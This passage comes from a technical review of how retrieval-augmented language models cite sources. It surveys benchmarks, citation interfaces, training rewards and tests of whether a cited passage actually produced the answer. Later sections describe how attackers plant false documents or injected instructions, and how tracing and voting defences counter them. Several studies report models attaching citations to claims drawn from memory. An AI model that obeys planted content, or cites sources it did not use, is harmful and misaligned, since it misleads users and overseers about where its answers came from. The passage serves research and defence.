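| The same, keeping the best-cited of four answers | 40.2% | 84.8% | 11.4% | 69.3% |
| Extract snippets from ten passages, then write | 41.4% | 65.3% | 14.3% | 50.4% |
| Search while writing | 32.4% | 58.3% | 13.4% | 45.6% |
| Write from memory, cite afterwards | 38.3% | 26.7% | 18.6% | 15.5% |

Correctness is the share of the expected short answers (for ASQA) or expected facts (for ELI5) that the response contains.

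Gao and colleagues found that writing from memory produced the most correct ELI5 answers but by far the worst citations. The answers were often right but didn't resemble any retrieved passage. Their version cited the most similar passage for each sentence, without a verifier or any revision. The result is therefore evidence against citing by similarity, but provides little evidence about write-first systems that verify and revise their answers.

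Extracting snippets first made the answers slightly more correct, partly because snippets from ten passages could fit into the prompt. But on ASQA, citation recall fell by 8 points, which Gao and colleagues attribute to information lost in extraction.

The system kept the best-cited of four answers, choosing it with the same automatic score that the benchmark reports. On ASQA, this selection raised citation recall from 75.3% to 83.9% by the automatic score, but only from 74.7% to 79.3% when people judged a sample of answers. About half of the apparent gain therefore came from picking answers that the automatic verifier overrated.

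### RARR: revising the draft

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, built a write-first system that does check and revise. It works on text from any language model:

1. A language model, PaLM, writes questions that cover the facts in the draft.
2. Google Search returns five web pages for each question, and a ranking model picks the most relevant stretch of four sentences.
3. PaLM compares the answer that the draft implies with the answer that the evidence implies.
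4. If they disagree, PaLM makes a small edit to bring the draft into line with the evidence.
5. The system returns the revised text with up to five pieces of evidence.

One draft stated that India's seventh Central Pay Commission was created in 2014 and submitted its report in 2016. The search found that the commission had reported in November 2015, so the system changed 2016 to 2015 and nothing else.

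Using a claim as the search query can bias the verdict on it, because such searches tend to find pages that repeat the claim, including outdated ones. One draft stated that California produces the most peaches in the United States. Searching for that sentence found an article that supported it, while searching for the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article that ranked South Carolina first.

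Human judges assessed 150 texts of each of three kinds. Editing raised the share of fully supported sentences from 35.4% to 43.4% in factual answers, from 24.5% to 31.5% in chains of reasoning, and from 13.2% to 28.3% in conversational replies. The edits kept the original intent in 90–96% of cases. An older editing system, EFEC, raised support for the factual answers to 48.3%, but kept the intent in only 16% of cases because it often reduced the answer to one sentence.

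Most sentences still lacked full support after RARR's edits, partly because the system tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence. In the leave example, it would probably have kept the six weeks' notice.

When PaLM extracted a short answer from each factual text, accuracy was about 5% higher after revision, but on yes-or-no questions that required reasoning, all the editing systems lowered accuracy slightly, by up to 2.6%. Some of RARR's edits introduced errors. A draft correctly stated that the series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC. The system changed this to MeTV after finding a page that invited people to watch the show on MeTV, which only broadcasts repeats. In another case, the system corrected the number of Homer Simpson's fingers to four per hand but left the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five.

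Researchers have used both projects to evaluate later methods. For example, *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) uses ALCE's datasets and scores, and *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) compares its method with RARR.

### Exact positions in the source

A marker that points to a whole document leaves the reader to find the relevant line, so some interfaces return the exact position of the cited text. Anthropic's *Citations* documents one such feature for developers who build on its Claude models. The developer supplies the documents, and the system splits them into sentences, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic adds source citations to Claude models*. The answer comes back in blocks of text. Each citation attached to a block gives the document's number, the quoted words, and the positions of their first character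 and of the character just after their last. In Anthropic's sample output, the 16-character quotation "The sky is blue." starts at 20 and ends at 36. AWS's *DocumentCharLocation* describes the same kind of record for Amazon's model-hosting service.

Anthropic's software copies the quoted words from the document, so the model can't misquote them. Anthropic therefore guarantees that every citation points to a real place in the supplied documents. Other systems can get a similar guarantee through string matching. They search the document for the exact words the model quoted and reject the citation if the words aren't there. A trivial difference, such as a line break in the middle of a quotation, can make the match fail, so systems often need to ignore spacing.

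Either method shows that the quoted words exist in the source, but not that they support the claim. The leave assistant could write "Employees in Ireland get 24 weeks" and cite the sentence "Employees in Spain get 24 weeks of paid parental leave", and the quotation would match the source exactly. A shortened quotation can even reverse the meaning. If a handbook contained the sentence "Employees on probation do not get 20 weeks of leave", the words "get 20 weeks of leave" would pass the check.

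A statement can also come back without a citation. According to the documentation, developers who extract data fields from an answer should check that each field has at least one citation, because the interface doesn't guarantee it. When the programmer Simon Willison tried the feature in January 2025, the first block of the answer was an introductory line and a heading, with no citation. The next block stated that 18 organizations had models ranking above the original GPT-4 and cited two sentences from his document that contained this figure, so the quotation supported the claim in this case.

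There is little public evidence on how often the text cited by Anthropic's Citations feature is enough to establish the claim. Anthropic's announcement quotes a customer, the financial software company Endex, as saying that its "source hallucinations and formatting issues" fell from 10% to 0%. That figure combines two kinds of error, and the feature rules out many formatting errors by design. McKay, in *Anthropic Launches "Citations" API for More Trustworthy responses from Claude*, mentions internal tests in which recall accuracy was up to 15% better than with developers' own solutions. Neither figure measures whether the cited text establishes the claim.

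### Citing during or after writing

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two main approaches using the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B, for nearly all methods. They used four datasets:

- ALCE
- LongBench-Cite, which has questions about long documents
- REASONS, which has sentences from scientific papers
- FEVER, which has short factual claims

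The "basic" methods in the table retrieve passages and ask the model to cite them. The "advanced" method for citing during writing adds step-by-step reasoning. The "advanced" method for citing afterwards searches for evidence and verifies it in several rounds.

| Dataset and method | During: correctness | During: coverage | After: correctness | After: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE, basic | 31.9% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 62.0% |
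| ALCE, advanced | 20.5% | 37.2% | 42.2% | 74.8% |
| LongBench-Cite, basic | 16.7% | 57.7% | 9.3% | 78.0% |
| LongBench-Cite, advanced | 12.1% | 65.2% | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| REASONS, basic | 28.2% | 80.2% | 27.2% | 81.4% |
| REASONS, advanced | 27.2% | 97.0% | 25.9% | 98.9% |
| FEVER, basic | 76.9% | 70.2% | 67.1% | 75.4% |
| FEVER, advanced | 93.7% | 27.2% | 76.6% | 74.4% |

Correctness here is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the system's citations that match the dataset's reference citations) and recall (the share of reference citations that the system found). Coverage is the share of reference citations that appear in the response.

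Citing after writing had higher coverage in all eight comparisons, and citing during writing had higher correctness in six, though some of these differences are tiny. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing after writing for high-stakes uses and citing during writing where precision matters most. This advice is reasonable if a missing source does more harm than a wrong one, but in medicine or law a wrong source may do more harm.

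The study's results are hard to interpret for several reasons. Coverage is defined almost identically to citation recall, yet on FEVER the advanced method for citing during writing scored 88.1% on recall and 27.2% on coverage. Only ALCE and LongBench-Cite involve answering questions. In the other two datasets, the statement already exists, so citing "during writing" means producing it again with a citation. Saxena and colleagues also identify retrieval as the main source of citation quality, but on ALCE the best result by far came from a model that cited afterwards without retrieval. It scored 88.1% on correctness, compared with 34.0% with retrieval. They don't explain this difference, and a scoring problem seems at least as likely as a real advantage.

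It is unclear from the study whether improving the citations made the answers worse. Two library experts checked 100 responses for each method and dataset. On average, 78% of responses with citations added afterwards passed a test called "answer correctness", compared with 69% of the others. But a response passed if its evidence supported every claim, so the test measured support rather than truth. The experts also found at least one source that was invented or from outside the collection in 37% of responses with citations added afterwards and 41% of the others, both high rates.

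### How much text a citation should cover

Of the papers that Schreieder and colleagues surveyed, 43% cite whole documents, 40% cite paragraphs and 12% cite single sentences. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* that models cite less accurately when they have to cite sentence by sentence, even though a single sentence seems the easiest to check.

In one experiment, four open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters received 585 questions from LongBench-Cite, along with the full source document for each. Researchers cut each document into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences and told the models to cite chunks by number. Only the numbering changed between chunk sizes, not the text. Another language model then judged each statement. Precision was the share of cited chunks with relevant information. Recall was 1 if the cited chunks together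 fully supported the statement, 0.5 if they partly did, and 0 otherwise. Citation F1 combines precision and recall.

Larger chunks contain more text, which could help by itself, so Wang and colleagues compared only statements that cited a similar total number of sentences. In all 16 combinations of model and total length, the best chunk size was larger than the smallest available, and in 12 of them it was four or eight sentences. F1 was 2–97% higher with the best chunk size than with the smallest, with a median gain of 40%. With Llama 3.3 70B and a total of 8 to 15 cited sentences, F1 was 0.37 for single sentences and 0.67 for eight-sentence chunks.

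One cause is that a fact often depends on neighbouring sentences. In one example, a sentence names Alberic III and the sentences after it describe a family relationship. The model answered correctly but cited only the sentence that names him, which doesn't support the answer on its own.

Part of the gain, however, comes from the scoring, because a chunk counts as precise if anything in it is relevant, which is more likely in a larger chunk. For GPT-OSS-120B, precision rose from 0.31 with two-sentence chunks to 0.85 with 16-sentence chunks. Recall doesn't have this bias, because the judge considers all the cited text together. Among longer citations, recall for the two largest models also peaked at eight sentences, so some of the improvement is real.

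Matching by total length may also compare statements of unequal difficulty. In the range of 8 to 15 sentences, a statement with eight-sentence chunks always cites exactly one chunk, while a statement with single-sentence chunks cites about ten separate sentences, which may mean it is unusually difficult. Wang and colleagues avoided this comparison in a further test, where they chose the best chunk size for each dataset on half of the questions and applied it to the other half. F1 rose by 16–30% over single-sentence citations. This is a more realistic estimate of the benefit, although the generous definition of precision still inflates it.

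When each model moved from single sentences to its best chunk size, the relative change in answer correctness ranged from a loss of 2.3% (from 63.1% to 61.7% for Llama 3.1 8B) to a gain of 4.4% (from 59.0% to 61.6% for GPT-OSS-120B). Citations therefore improved with little or no loss of answer quality, but the reader has to search a longer passage for the relevant words. The best size also depends on the task. For Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the longer citation sizes was 16 sentences for summaries of government reports and four for questions that combine facts from several articles.

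### Citations that name a document and quote it

Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, required a document's identifier and a word-for-word quotation after every claim. They tested three ways to get this from Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B:

- **Prompting:** the instructions describe the format, and nothing enforces it.
- **Constrained writing:** at each step, software blocks any token that would break the format or depart from the document's wording. If the attempt fails, the model gets up to three more.
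- **Repair:** the model writes freely. If a quotation is slightly wrong, software replaces it with the most similar text in the document that the model named. The two texts must have a word overlap of at least 0.7, measured as the number of shared words divided by the number of different words in both.

The experiments used 580 questions from ASQA, 678 from BioASQ (biomedicine) and 1,519 from ExpertQA (32 fields). Each cell below gives three scores out of 100. The first measures whether the system cited the right documents, the second how closely its quotations match the reference evidence, and the third how similar the claim and quotation are in meaning.

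| Method | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, prompting | 33.9 / 12.8 / 56.6 | 58.1 / 6.2 / 64.9 | 56.4 / 5.6 / 64.6 |
| Qwen, constrained | 74.6 / 55.1 / 51.6 | 43.4 / 17.4 / 53.5 | 65.8 / 27.2 / 53.5 |
| Qwen, repair | 81.0 / 61.9 / 52.2 | 49.3 / 24.2 / 56.8 | 53.9 / 28.4 / 56.8 |
| Gemma, prompting | 18.2 / 12.4 / 63.6 | 36.6 / 28.8 / 69.4 | 42.2 / 16.0 / 69.2 |
| Gemma, constrained | 39.4 / 30.0 / 72.2 | 38.9 / 20.8 / 76.1 | 56.1 / 27.3 / 68.0 |
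| Gemma, repair | 53.2 / 41.8 / 73.5 | 43.4 / 20.9 / 71.9 | 44.2 / 30.1 / 69.0 |
| Write first, then retrieve sentences | 93.7 / 75.1 / 42.9 | 47.4 / 16.8 / 57.3 | 82.5 / 32.7 / 42.4 |

The methods identified the right document more easily than the right words within it. The document scores on ASQA are less impressive than they look, because each question came with only 1.6 documents on average. On BioASQ, where every question came with five documents, 81.8% of the citations pointed to the first two documents.

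Enforcing the format usually improved the quotations, but not for Gemma on BioASQ. The constrained method allows only exact quotations, yet on BioASQ their match with the reference evidence scored about 17 for Qwen and 21 for Gemma. A quotation can score low and still be useful, because string matching misses other sentences that may support the claim equally well. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, gave high average support scores to the quotations from all three methods.

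Yeginbergen and colleagues conclude that their approach offers the best balance, but on ASQA and ExpertQA a simple write-first method found the right documents and the right words more often. Gemma wrote the answer, and a search then looked for matching sentences in the documents supplied with the question. This method's quotations were less similar to the claims, but similarity may be a poor measure of support, because a model that writes a claim and its quotation together will tend to make them alike.

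In this study, stricter citation rules sometimes lowered answer quality. On BioASQ's yes-or-no questions, the score was 38.6 without citations, 81.8 with prompting, 69.5 with repair and 63.9 with constrained writing. On ExpertQA's yes-or-no questions, the corresponding scores were 49.0, 60.7, 48.4 and 38.5. Prompting for citations therefore raised the scores, but enforcing them removed some or all of the gain. Yeginbergen and colleagues note that prompted models often answered these questions without citing anything, so they don't regard prompting's higher scores as good performance. The answers were still correct more often, which a designer has to weigh against the missing citations. On BioASQ's short factual questions, however, repair and constrained writing both scored about 52, compared with 42.2 for prompting.

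On ASQA, about 40% of attempts under the enforced formats ended with a message that the question could not be answered from the documents. Yeginbergen and colleagues had already removed documents without explicit evidence, so at least some of these refusals were probably unnecessary, though a refusal is still better than an invented quotation.

### Rewarding citations during training

Training can also reward good citations directly. In the systems described here, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *GenProve* (2026) scores each answer on its content and on how well its links match those in a reference answer. Each link identifies a document and a sentence, and labels the relation between source and claim as quotation, compression or inference. A reader could use these labels to decide which claims to check most carefully.

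A reward for citations could teach a model to write well-cited wrong answers. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), which trains search agents, prevents this with the formula

R = (1 − α) · A + α · A · C

Here A is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. C is the answer's score on a checklist about its evidence, divided by the highest such score in the group, and α sets the weight of the checklist. With α = 0.3, a correct answer earns 1 if it has the highest checklist score in the group and 0.85 if it has half that score. A wrong answer earns 0 regardless of its checklist score.

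In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a citation reward. They trained an 8-billion-parameter deep research agent, first on examples and then with rewards. Most of the reward came from checklists that a language model wrote for each question and updated during training. A smaller part was for citations that supported the agent's claims. The reward stage raised the agent's score from 72.3 to 88.3 on a benchmark of scientific questions that measures citation precision and recall as well as content. The agent's answers to health questions also improved, with the score rising from 38.1 to 52.8.

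The agent could also have raised its citation precision by copying retrieved text word for word, since a passage always supports its own wording. Shao and colleagues use the checklists to penalize such tricks when they appear.

The citation reward seems to have contributed little. The researchers split one training run into a branch with this reward and one without it, and the two performed about equally well. They credit the gains to the checklists instead. But both branches came from the same run, so the agent may already have learned to cite well before the split.

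## Experiments on which passage produced the answer

If the leave assistant writes "20 weeks" from memory and then cites the 2026 handbook, a verifier finds nothing wrong with the citation. To test whether an answer relied on the retrieved passages, researchers therefore alter the passages and see how the answer or its citations change.

### Moving an answer's words into another passage

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, define reliance under the name "citation faithfulness". A citation that links a statement s to a document a is faithful if it meets three conditions:

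- The document a is among the retrieved documents.
- It supports s.
- It had a causal effect on s.

If the model instead answers from memory and then looks for a document that matches, they call the citation post-rationalized. In their example, a model writes that the capital of Germany is Berlin. One document states this, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model cites the second document, a verifier can detect that it doesn't support the answer, but if the model cites the first, the verifier can't determine whether the model used it.

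*Advancing ESG Intelligence* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three conditions as a scoring criterion for reports on sustainable finance. A judge who has only the finished report and its sources can check the first two conditions but not the third, which concerns how the model wrote the report.

Wallat and colleagues therefore derive two consequences that researchers can test. If the relevant information in the cited document changes, the model should change its statement or reach it in another way. And if irrelevant text is added while the answer stays the same, the citation should stay where it was. Their experiment tests the second consequence on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to write answers with citations. The questions came from Natural Questions, each with five Wikipedia passages:

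1. The model answers with citations.
2. The researchers take a cited phrase, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", and append it to a different document.
3. The model answers again with the altered document in its context.
4. They count how often the model now cites the altered document for that phrase.

The phrase reappeared in 63–70% of the new answers. When the researchers added it to a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of these cases (116 of 936). The rate was 55% for documents that the first answer cited for something else and 57% for documents that the model had judged relevant but not cited.

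The last figure is how often one model, Command R+, cited a document after researchers had put the answer's own words into it. The abstract describes the result more broadly, as showing that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes it even more broadly, as the share of citations in current systems generally that models add after answering from memory. The experiment doesn't show that the answer came from memory, because the model may have read the fact in the right document and then cited the wrong one. Command R+ can also cite several documents for one phrase, so the altered document may have been added to the original citation rather than replacing it.

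### A repeat with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a stricter version on Qwen2.5-7B. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the altered passage only by replacing the original citation. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a Batman cartoon's plot summary. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article on Ledger was still in its context.

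The citation moved in this way for 14.0% of the sentences on Natural Questions, 9.1% and 14.8% on two other sets of Wikipedia questions, and only 2.9% on questions about web text. These rates are far below 57%, but the model, prompt and counting method all differ from the original, so the gap has no single explanation.

Khan and Bhuyan also checked how often the model would have cited the altered passage without the added words, a control that the original experiment lacked. For relevant but uncited passages, the rate is zero by design, because removing the words restores the first prompt exactly. For passages already cited for another sentence, the result depends on which citations count. If a citation anywhere in the answer counts, the model cited 79–90% of them after the insertion, down from 100% before. When only citations on the sentence in question count, the rate is 10.6–19.7%.

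Even the controlled rates could partly reflect the instruction to answer from the passages, since a model may be following it when it cites a passage that contains the words. Khan and Bhuyan raise this objection themselves but did not check by hand how often it applies.

They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. None of them cited more reliably than the original model, and one was 3.0 percentage points worse on the web questions. The agents had to work from five fixed passages instead of searching for themselves, so the result may not apply to their normal use.

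### How one model decides to cite

The cartoon case suggests that a superficial match can be enough to prompt a citation. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama 3.1 8B. They gave it short questions, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated one. They then copied the output of one internal component at a time from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more or less likely to start a citation.

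Many components contributed to the decision. An early one marks a name that appears in both the document and the question, and later layers pass this mark along. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive components. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing can run in parallel with answering, so a correct answer followed by a correct citation doesn't show that the model derived one from the other.

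Because the unrelated document was about a different subject, matching names was enough to tell the two documents apart, so the experiment provides limited evidence about more careful checking. A harder test would use two documents that both mention Uganda, only one of which gives its capital.

### Changing the fact in the passages

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test the first consequence that Wallat and colleagues derived. They find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it with a false one throughout the passages, and ask the question again. If the model now gives the false number, it took it from the passages, but if it repeats the original, it must have learned that number in training, because the number no longer appears anywhere in its context.

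For a question about who plays Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, the altered passages dated the film to 1952. Qwen2.5-7B still wrote 1977 but cited three of those passages. For another question, it reported that the first iPhone came out in 1967, as its altered passages stated, which shows that it relied on them.

On 800 ASQA questions, the share of claims from memory rose from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (half a billion parameters) to 13.3% for the largest (about 15 billion). Llama 3.1 8B reached 15.7%, almost twice the rate of the Qwen model of similar size. For the four models with at least three billion parameters, 89–100% of claims from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for claims from passages.

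The rate depends on how far the researchers moved the year:

| Change to the year | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18–40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120–200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Rejecting an impossible date is good judgement, so tests with larger changes partly measure common sense. Abbas and colleagues regard the result for the smallest change as the closest approximation to reliance on the passages. In about a quarter of all cases, Qwen2.5 14B reported the altered value, also gave the value learned in training, and flagged the source as apparently wrong. This is more useful than giving either value alone. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages.

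Small oversights can distort this kind of test. At first the researchers edited the text of each passage but not its title, so a model could still read the right year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Editing the titles too reduced the measured rate for Qwen2.5 7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

The test is also limited to answers that share a number with the passages, which made up about 70% of answers on ASQA but at most 22% on two other benchmarks. Another 19–24% of cases gave no clear result. The largest model tested is small by current standards, so the rate for leading models is unknown.

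### Removing passages and scoring the answer again

Substitution needs a specific fact to alter. A more general method is to remove a passage and measure how much less likely the answer becomes:

score(d) = P(answer | all passages) − P(answer | all passages except d)

This takes one extra run of the model for each passage, but each run only scores the existing answer instead of writing a new one. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation by using a smaller model to discard most of the sources first.

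Suppose the leave assistant has three passages: the 2026 Irish handbook, the managers' guide and the return-to-work page. Only the handbook gives the 20 weeks. In a second version, a staff newsletter that repeats the figure replaces the managers' guide. The table gives invented probabilities that the model writes "20 weeks".

| Passages in the prompt | Only the handbook has the figure | The newsletter has it too |
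|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Without the handbook | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Without the managers' guide or the newsletter | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Without the return-to-work page | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Return-to-work page alone | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the first version, the handbook scores 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 and the other two passages score 0. In the second, all three score 0, so the handbook and the newsletter look as irrelevant as the return-to-work page. Only removing both at once reveals that the answer depends on them.

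The model's memory can act as a second source in the same way. If the model would write "20 weeks" with probability 0.85 without any passages, the handbook's score in the first version can be at most 0.05, even if the model did read the figure in the handbook. When memory and passage agree, there may be no single answer to which one produced the claim.

### Fitting a model to random removals

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, made removal cheaper and partly solved the problem of duplicates. Their method works as follows:

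1. Remove a random half of the sources, on average, and calculate the probability p of the original answer. A source is usually a single sentence.
2. Repeat this with other random selections, 32 times or more.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts the result from which sources were present: log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d. Here vᵢ is 1 if source i was present and 0 if it was not. A penalty pushes the weights of unimportant sources to 0.
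4. Use each weight wᵢ as the score of source i.

In one example, 32 removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences, while removing one sentence at a time would have taken 98. So few are needed because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. The 32 runs can happen in parallel and be reused for every sentence of an answer. On three benchmarks and two models, the scores generally predicted the effect of removals at least as well as the alternatives Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried.

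In the leave example, a formula of this kind gives credit to both copies. If we fit it, for simplicity, to the plain probabilities of all eight combinations of passages, the handbook gets a weight of 0.8 in the first version, and the handbook and the newsletter get 0.4 each in the second. Weights of 0.4 are fairer than 0, but the fit is poor because a formula that adds up separate effects can't represent a case where either passage is enough. It predicts a probability of 1.1 when both are present and 0.3 when neither is.

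More copies make the problem worse. If five passages each contain the figure, a passage makes a difference only when the other four are absent, so its weight falls to 0.8/16, or 0.05. A random selection leaves out all five once in 32 tries on average, so a run of 32 removals might never show the drop. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected their method to struggle with repeated information. They suggest setting some removals aside to check the formula's predictions before trusting its scores.

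A statement that follows from the model's previous sentence can also end up without a source. In the answer "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age depends on the first sentence, which stays in place while the method removes sources.

### How well these scores detect memory

Abbas and colleagues used their substitution results to grade ten methods that need less computation. A method's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen claim from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen claim from the passages, so 0.5 is chance. Removing single passages scored between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on the model. ContextCite, tested only on Qwen2.5 7B, scored 0.51.

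The best methods compare the model's probabilities at the disputed number with and without passages, and they averaged 0.79. A deployed system wouldn't know which number to examine, and when Abbas and colleagues checked every number in the answer, the score for Qwen2.5 7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67. Even with the position known, at most 45% of the flagged claims came from memory, so most warnings would have been false alarms.

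The methods mainly detect whether the model already knew the fact. Qwen2.5 7B could produce 220 of the claims without passages, but it usually still followed the passage when given one. The substitution test attributed only 13.2% of these claims to memory, compared with 2.9% of the claims the model could not produce without passages.

Entailment models performed at chance, with the main one scoring between 0.45 and 0.55. They were given the altered passages, which no longer contained the number the answering model had remembered, so they should have rejected those citations. This shows that they failed to detect a changed year. Abbas and colleagues argue instead that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so checking for support can't reveal the problem. That argument is sound for ordinary passages, but the altered passages no longer agreed with the remembered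 answer.

### Tracing by attention

A third approach uses the model's attention weights. As the model writes each token, each attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens before it. A passage that receives a large share may have shaped the answer. Collecting the weights takes only one pass over the prompt and the answer.

High attention to a passage does not prove that the passage influenced the answer. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues used attention as a baseline, it came close to ContextCite on Llama 3 8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. *The Deterministic Horizon* argues that attention can't identify post-rationalized citations, because a model attends to the passage it cites whether or not the answer came from there.

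*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) identifies two further difficulties. A few tokens, often full stops, collect most of a passage's attention, and the rest add noise. Duplicates also split attention. If m tokens look identical to the model, each can receive at most 1/m of the weight, so five copies get at most 20% each.

AttnTrace therefore scores each passage by its five most attended tokens. It also repeats the calculation on 30 random selections, each containing 40% of the passages, and averages the scores. With five copies in the context, a selection contains two on average, which leaves more attention for each.

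### Documents planted to mislead

Wang and colleagues built the method for attacks, where duplicates are likely because an attacker who wants a false answer may plant several documents that repeat it. A planted document can contain a false statement, which they call knowledge corruption, or an instruction to the model, known as prompt injection.

A relevance grader is poorly suited to stopping a false statement planted by an attacker, because it judges whether a passage helps to answer the question, and the attacker writes the document to do that. Suppose someone adds a page to the company's internal site saying that employees in Ireland get 30 weeks of paid parental leave. The page is more relevant than the managers' guide, and conformal calibration would only make the grader more certain to keep it. The verifier would then confirm that the page supports "30 weeks". The answer would be false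 even though it was relevant, supported and based on the page it cites. Unlike ordinary distracting passages, which get through because they resemble an answer, this page does answer the question. A grader that also rates a document's origin could help, provided that the attacker can't write to a trusted site.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Once someone notices the false answer, tracing can find the documents that led to it. *TracLLM* (2025), an earlier tool for this purpose, combines several removal-based scores and narrows the search by discarding parts of the context step by step.

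Wang and colleagues compared the methods on three question-answering benchmarks. For each question they planted five false documents in the collection, retrieved 50 texts and had each method name the five most responsible. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers. The table gives the share of the named texts that were planted:

| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Seconds per answer (Natural Questions) |
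|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one text at a time | 24% | 27% | 34% | 32.5 |
| ContextCite | 83% | 74% | 74% | 179.5 |
| *TracLLM* | 89% | 80% | 78% | 144.2 |
| Keep only one text at a time | 87% | 77% | 74% | 1.8 |
| Plain average of attention | 87% | 75% | 84% | 0.8 |
| The model's own citations | 74% | 68% | 61% | 0.9 |
| *AttnTrace* | 96% | 95% | 89% | 8.5 |

Removing one text at a time fails because four other copies remain, the same problem as in the leave example. Keeping only one text at a time avoids this problem and is very fast, but it can miss documents that mislead the model only in combination. ContextCite did better in its own paper's test, ranking an injected instruction first more than 95% of the time. Repeated documents are a likely reason for the difference.

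The traced documents caused most of the false answers. In a test with three planted documents per question on Natural Questions, the model gave the attacker's answer 49% of the time. After Wang and colleagues deleted the five texts that AttnTrace identified, it did so 4% of the time, about the same as the 6% without an attack. For answers written by GPT-5, the rate fell from 42% to 4%. GPT-5's attention weights are not public, so they ran the tracing on Llama 3.1 8B. This worked because the same documents influenced both models, but subtler influences may not be shared between models.

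All these methods assume that someone has already recognized the answer as wrong. AttnTrace always returns as many texts as the user requests, so a user who requests five would get five harmless texts after a harmless answer. For injected instructions, Wang and colleagues avoid this assumption by giving the three texts that AttnTrace ranks highest to DataSentinel, a detector for such instructions. DataSentinel wrongly flagged every clean long context when it was given the whole context, and 6% of them when it was given only the three texts, though it then missed up to 21% of the attacks.

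### Answering from each passage in isolation

A system can also limit the damage from an attack before anyone notices it. RobustRAG, a defence from 2024, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. A planted document can't affect how the model reads the others, which makes it possible to prove a bound on the damage.

The simplest way to combine the answers is a vote. Suppose the correct answer gets n₁ votes from the retrieved passages and the runner-up gets n₂. An attacker who can replace at most m passages takes up to m votes from the first and adds up to m to the second. The correct answer is certain to win if

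n₁ − m > n₂ + m, or equivalently n₁ − n₂ > 2m

If seven of ten passages give "20 weeks", one gives "14 weeks" and two give no answer, the margin is six votes. Two planted passages cannot change this result, whatever they contain, but three could produce a tie at four votes each by replacing passages that gave "20 weeks". For attacks with up to m planted passages, the share of test questions that the system answers correctly with a margin above 2m is a guaranteed minimum accuracy on the test set.

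The guarantee depends on the limit m, which the designer has to assume. An attacker who can place ten pages in the top ten results wins every vote. The method also needs many passages that independently contain the answer, which popular web questions often have. In the original leave example, only the 2026 handbook gives 20 weeks and only the 2023 handbook gives 14, so the vote is tied before any attack. The method does even worse on the question about the payroll manager's leave, because no single passage answers it.

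Ten passages require ten runs of the model instead of one. The total amount of passage text stays the same, and the runs can take place in parallel, so the computation and time required rise less than tenfold. The more serious drawback is that the model can't combine evidence from different passages, because each run sees only one.

### Whether reliance matters if the passage supports the claim

Rashkin and colleagues' definition of attribution leaves out how the model arrived at a statement. That is reasonable for the employee, because she can confirm the figure in the handbook however the model produced it. Most citation methods aim only to cite sources that support the statement.

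The company that runs the assistant has more reason to care whether the assistant relies on the passage. If the company raises the leave from 20 to 22 weeks and updates the handbook, an assistant that relies on the passage will give the new figure at once, but one that answers from memory will keep saying "20 weeks" and may cite the new edition. Every citation before the change was correct, so checking for support could not have predicted the error. A verifier should catch it afterwards, but the entailment models in Abbas and colleagues' experiment missed changes of this kind. The company can run the substitution test in advance on a sample of questions, generating one more answer for each. This would estimate how often the assistant ignores its documents, even though the methods that need less computation are too inaccurate to flag individual citations.

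For audits, *The Deterministic Horizon* proposes that a regulatory decision may cite a paragraph only if removing that paragraph would change the decision. This would expose citations added for show, but it is too strict as a general rule. If two paragraphs each justify the decision, removing either one changes nothing, so the rule would disallow citing either.

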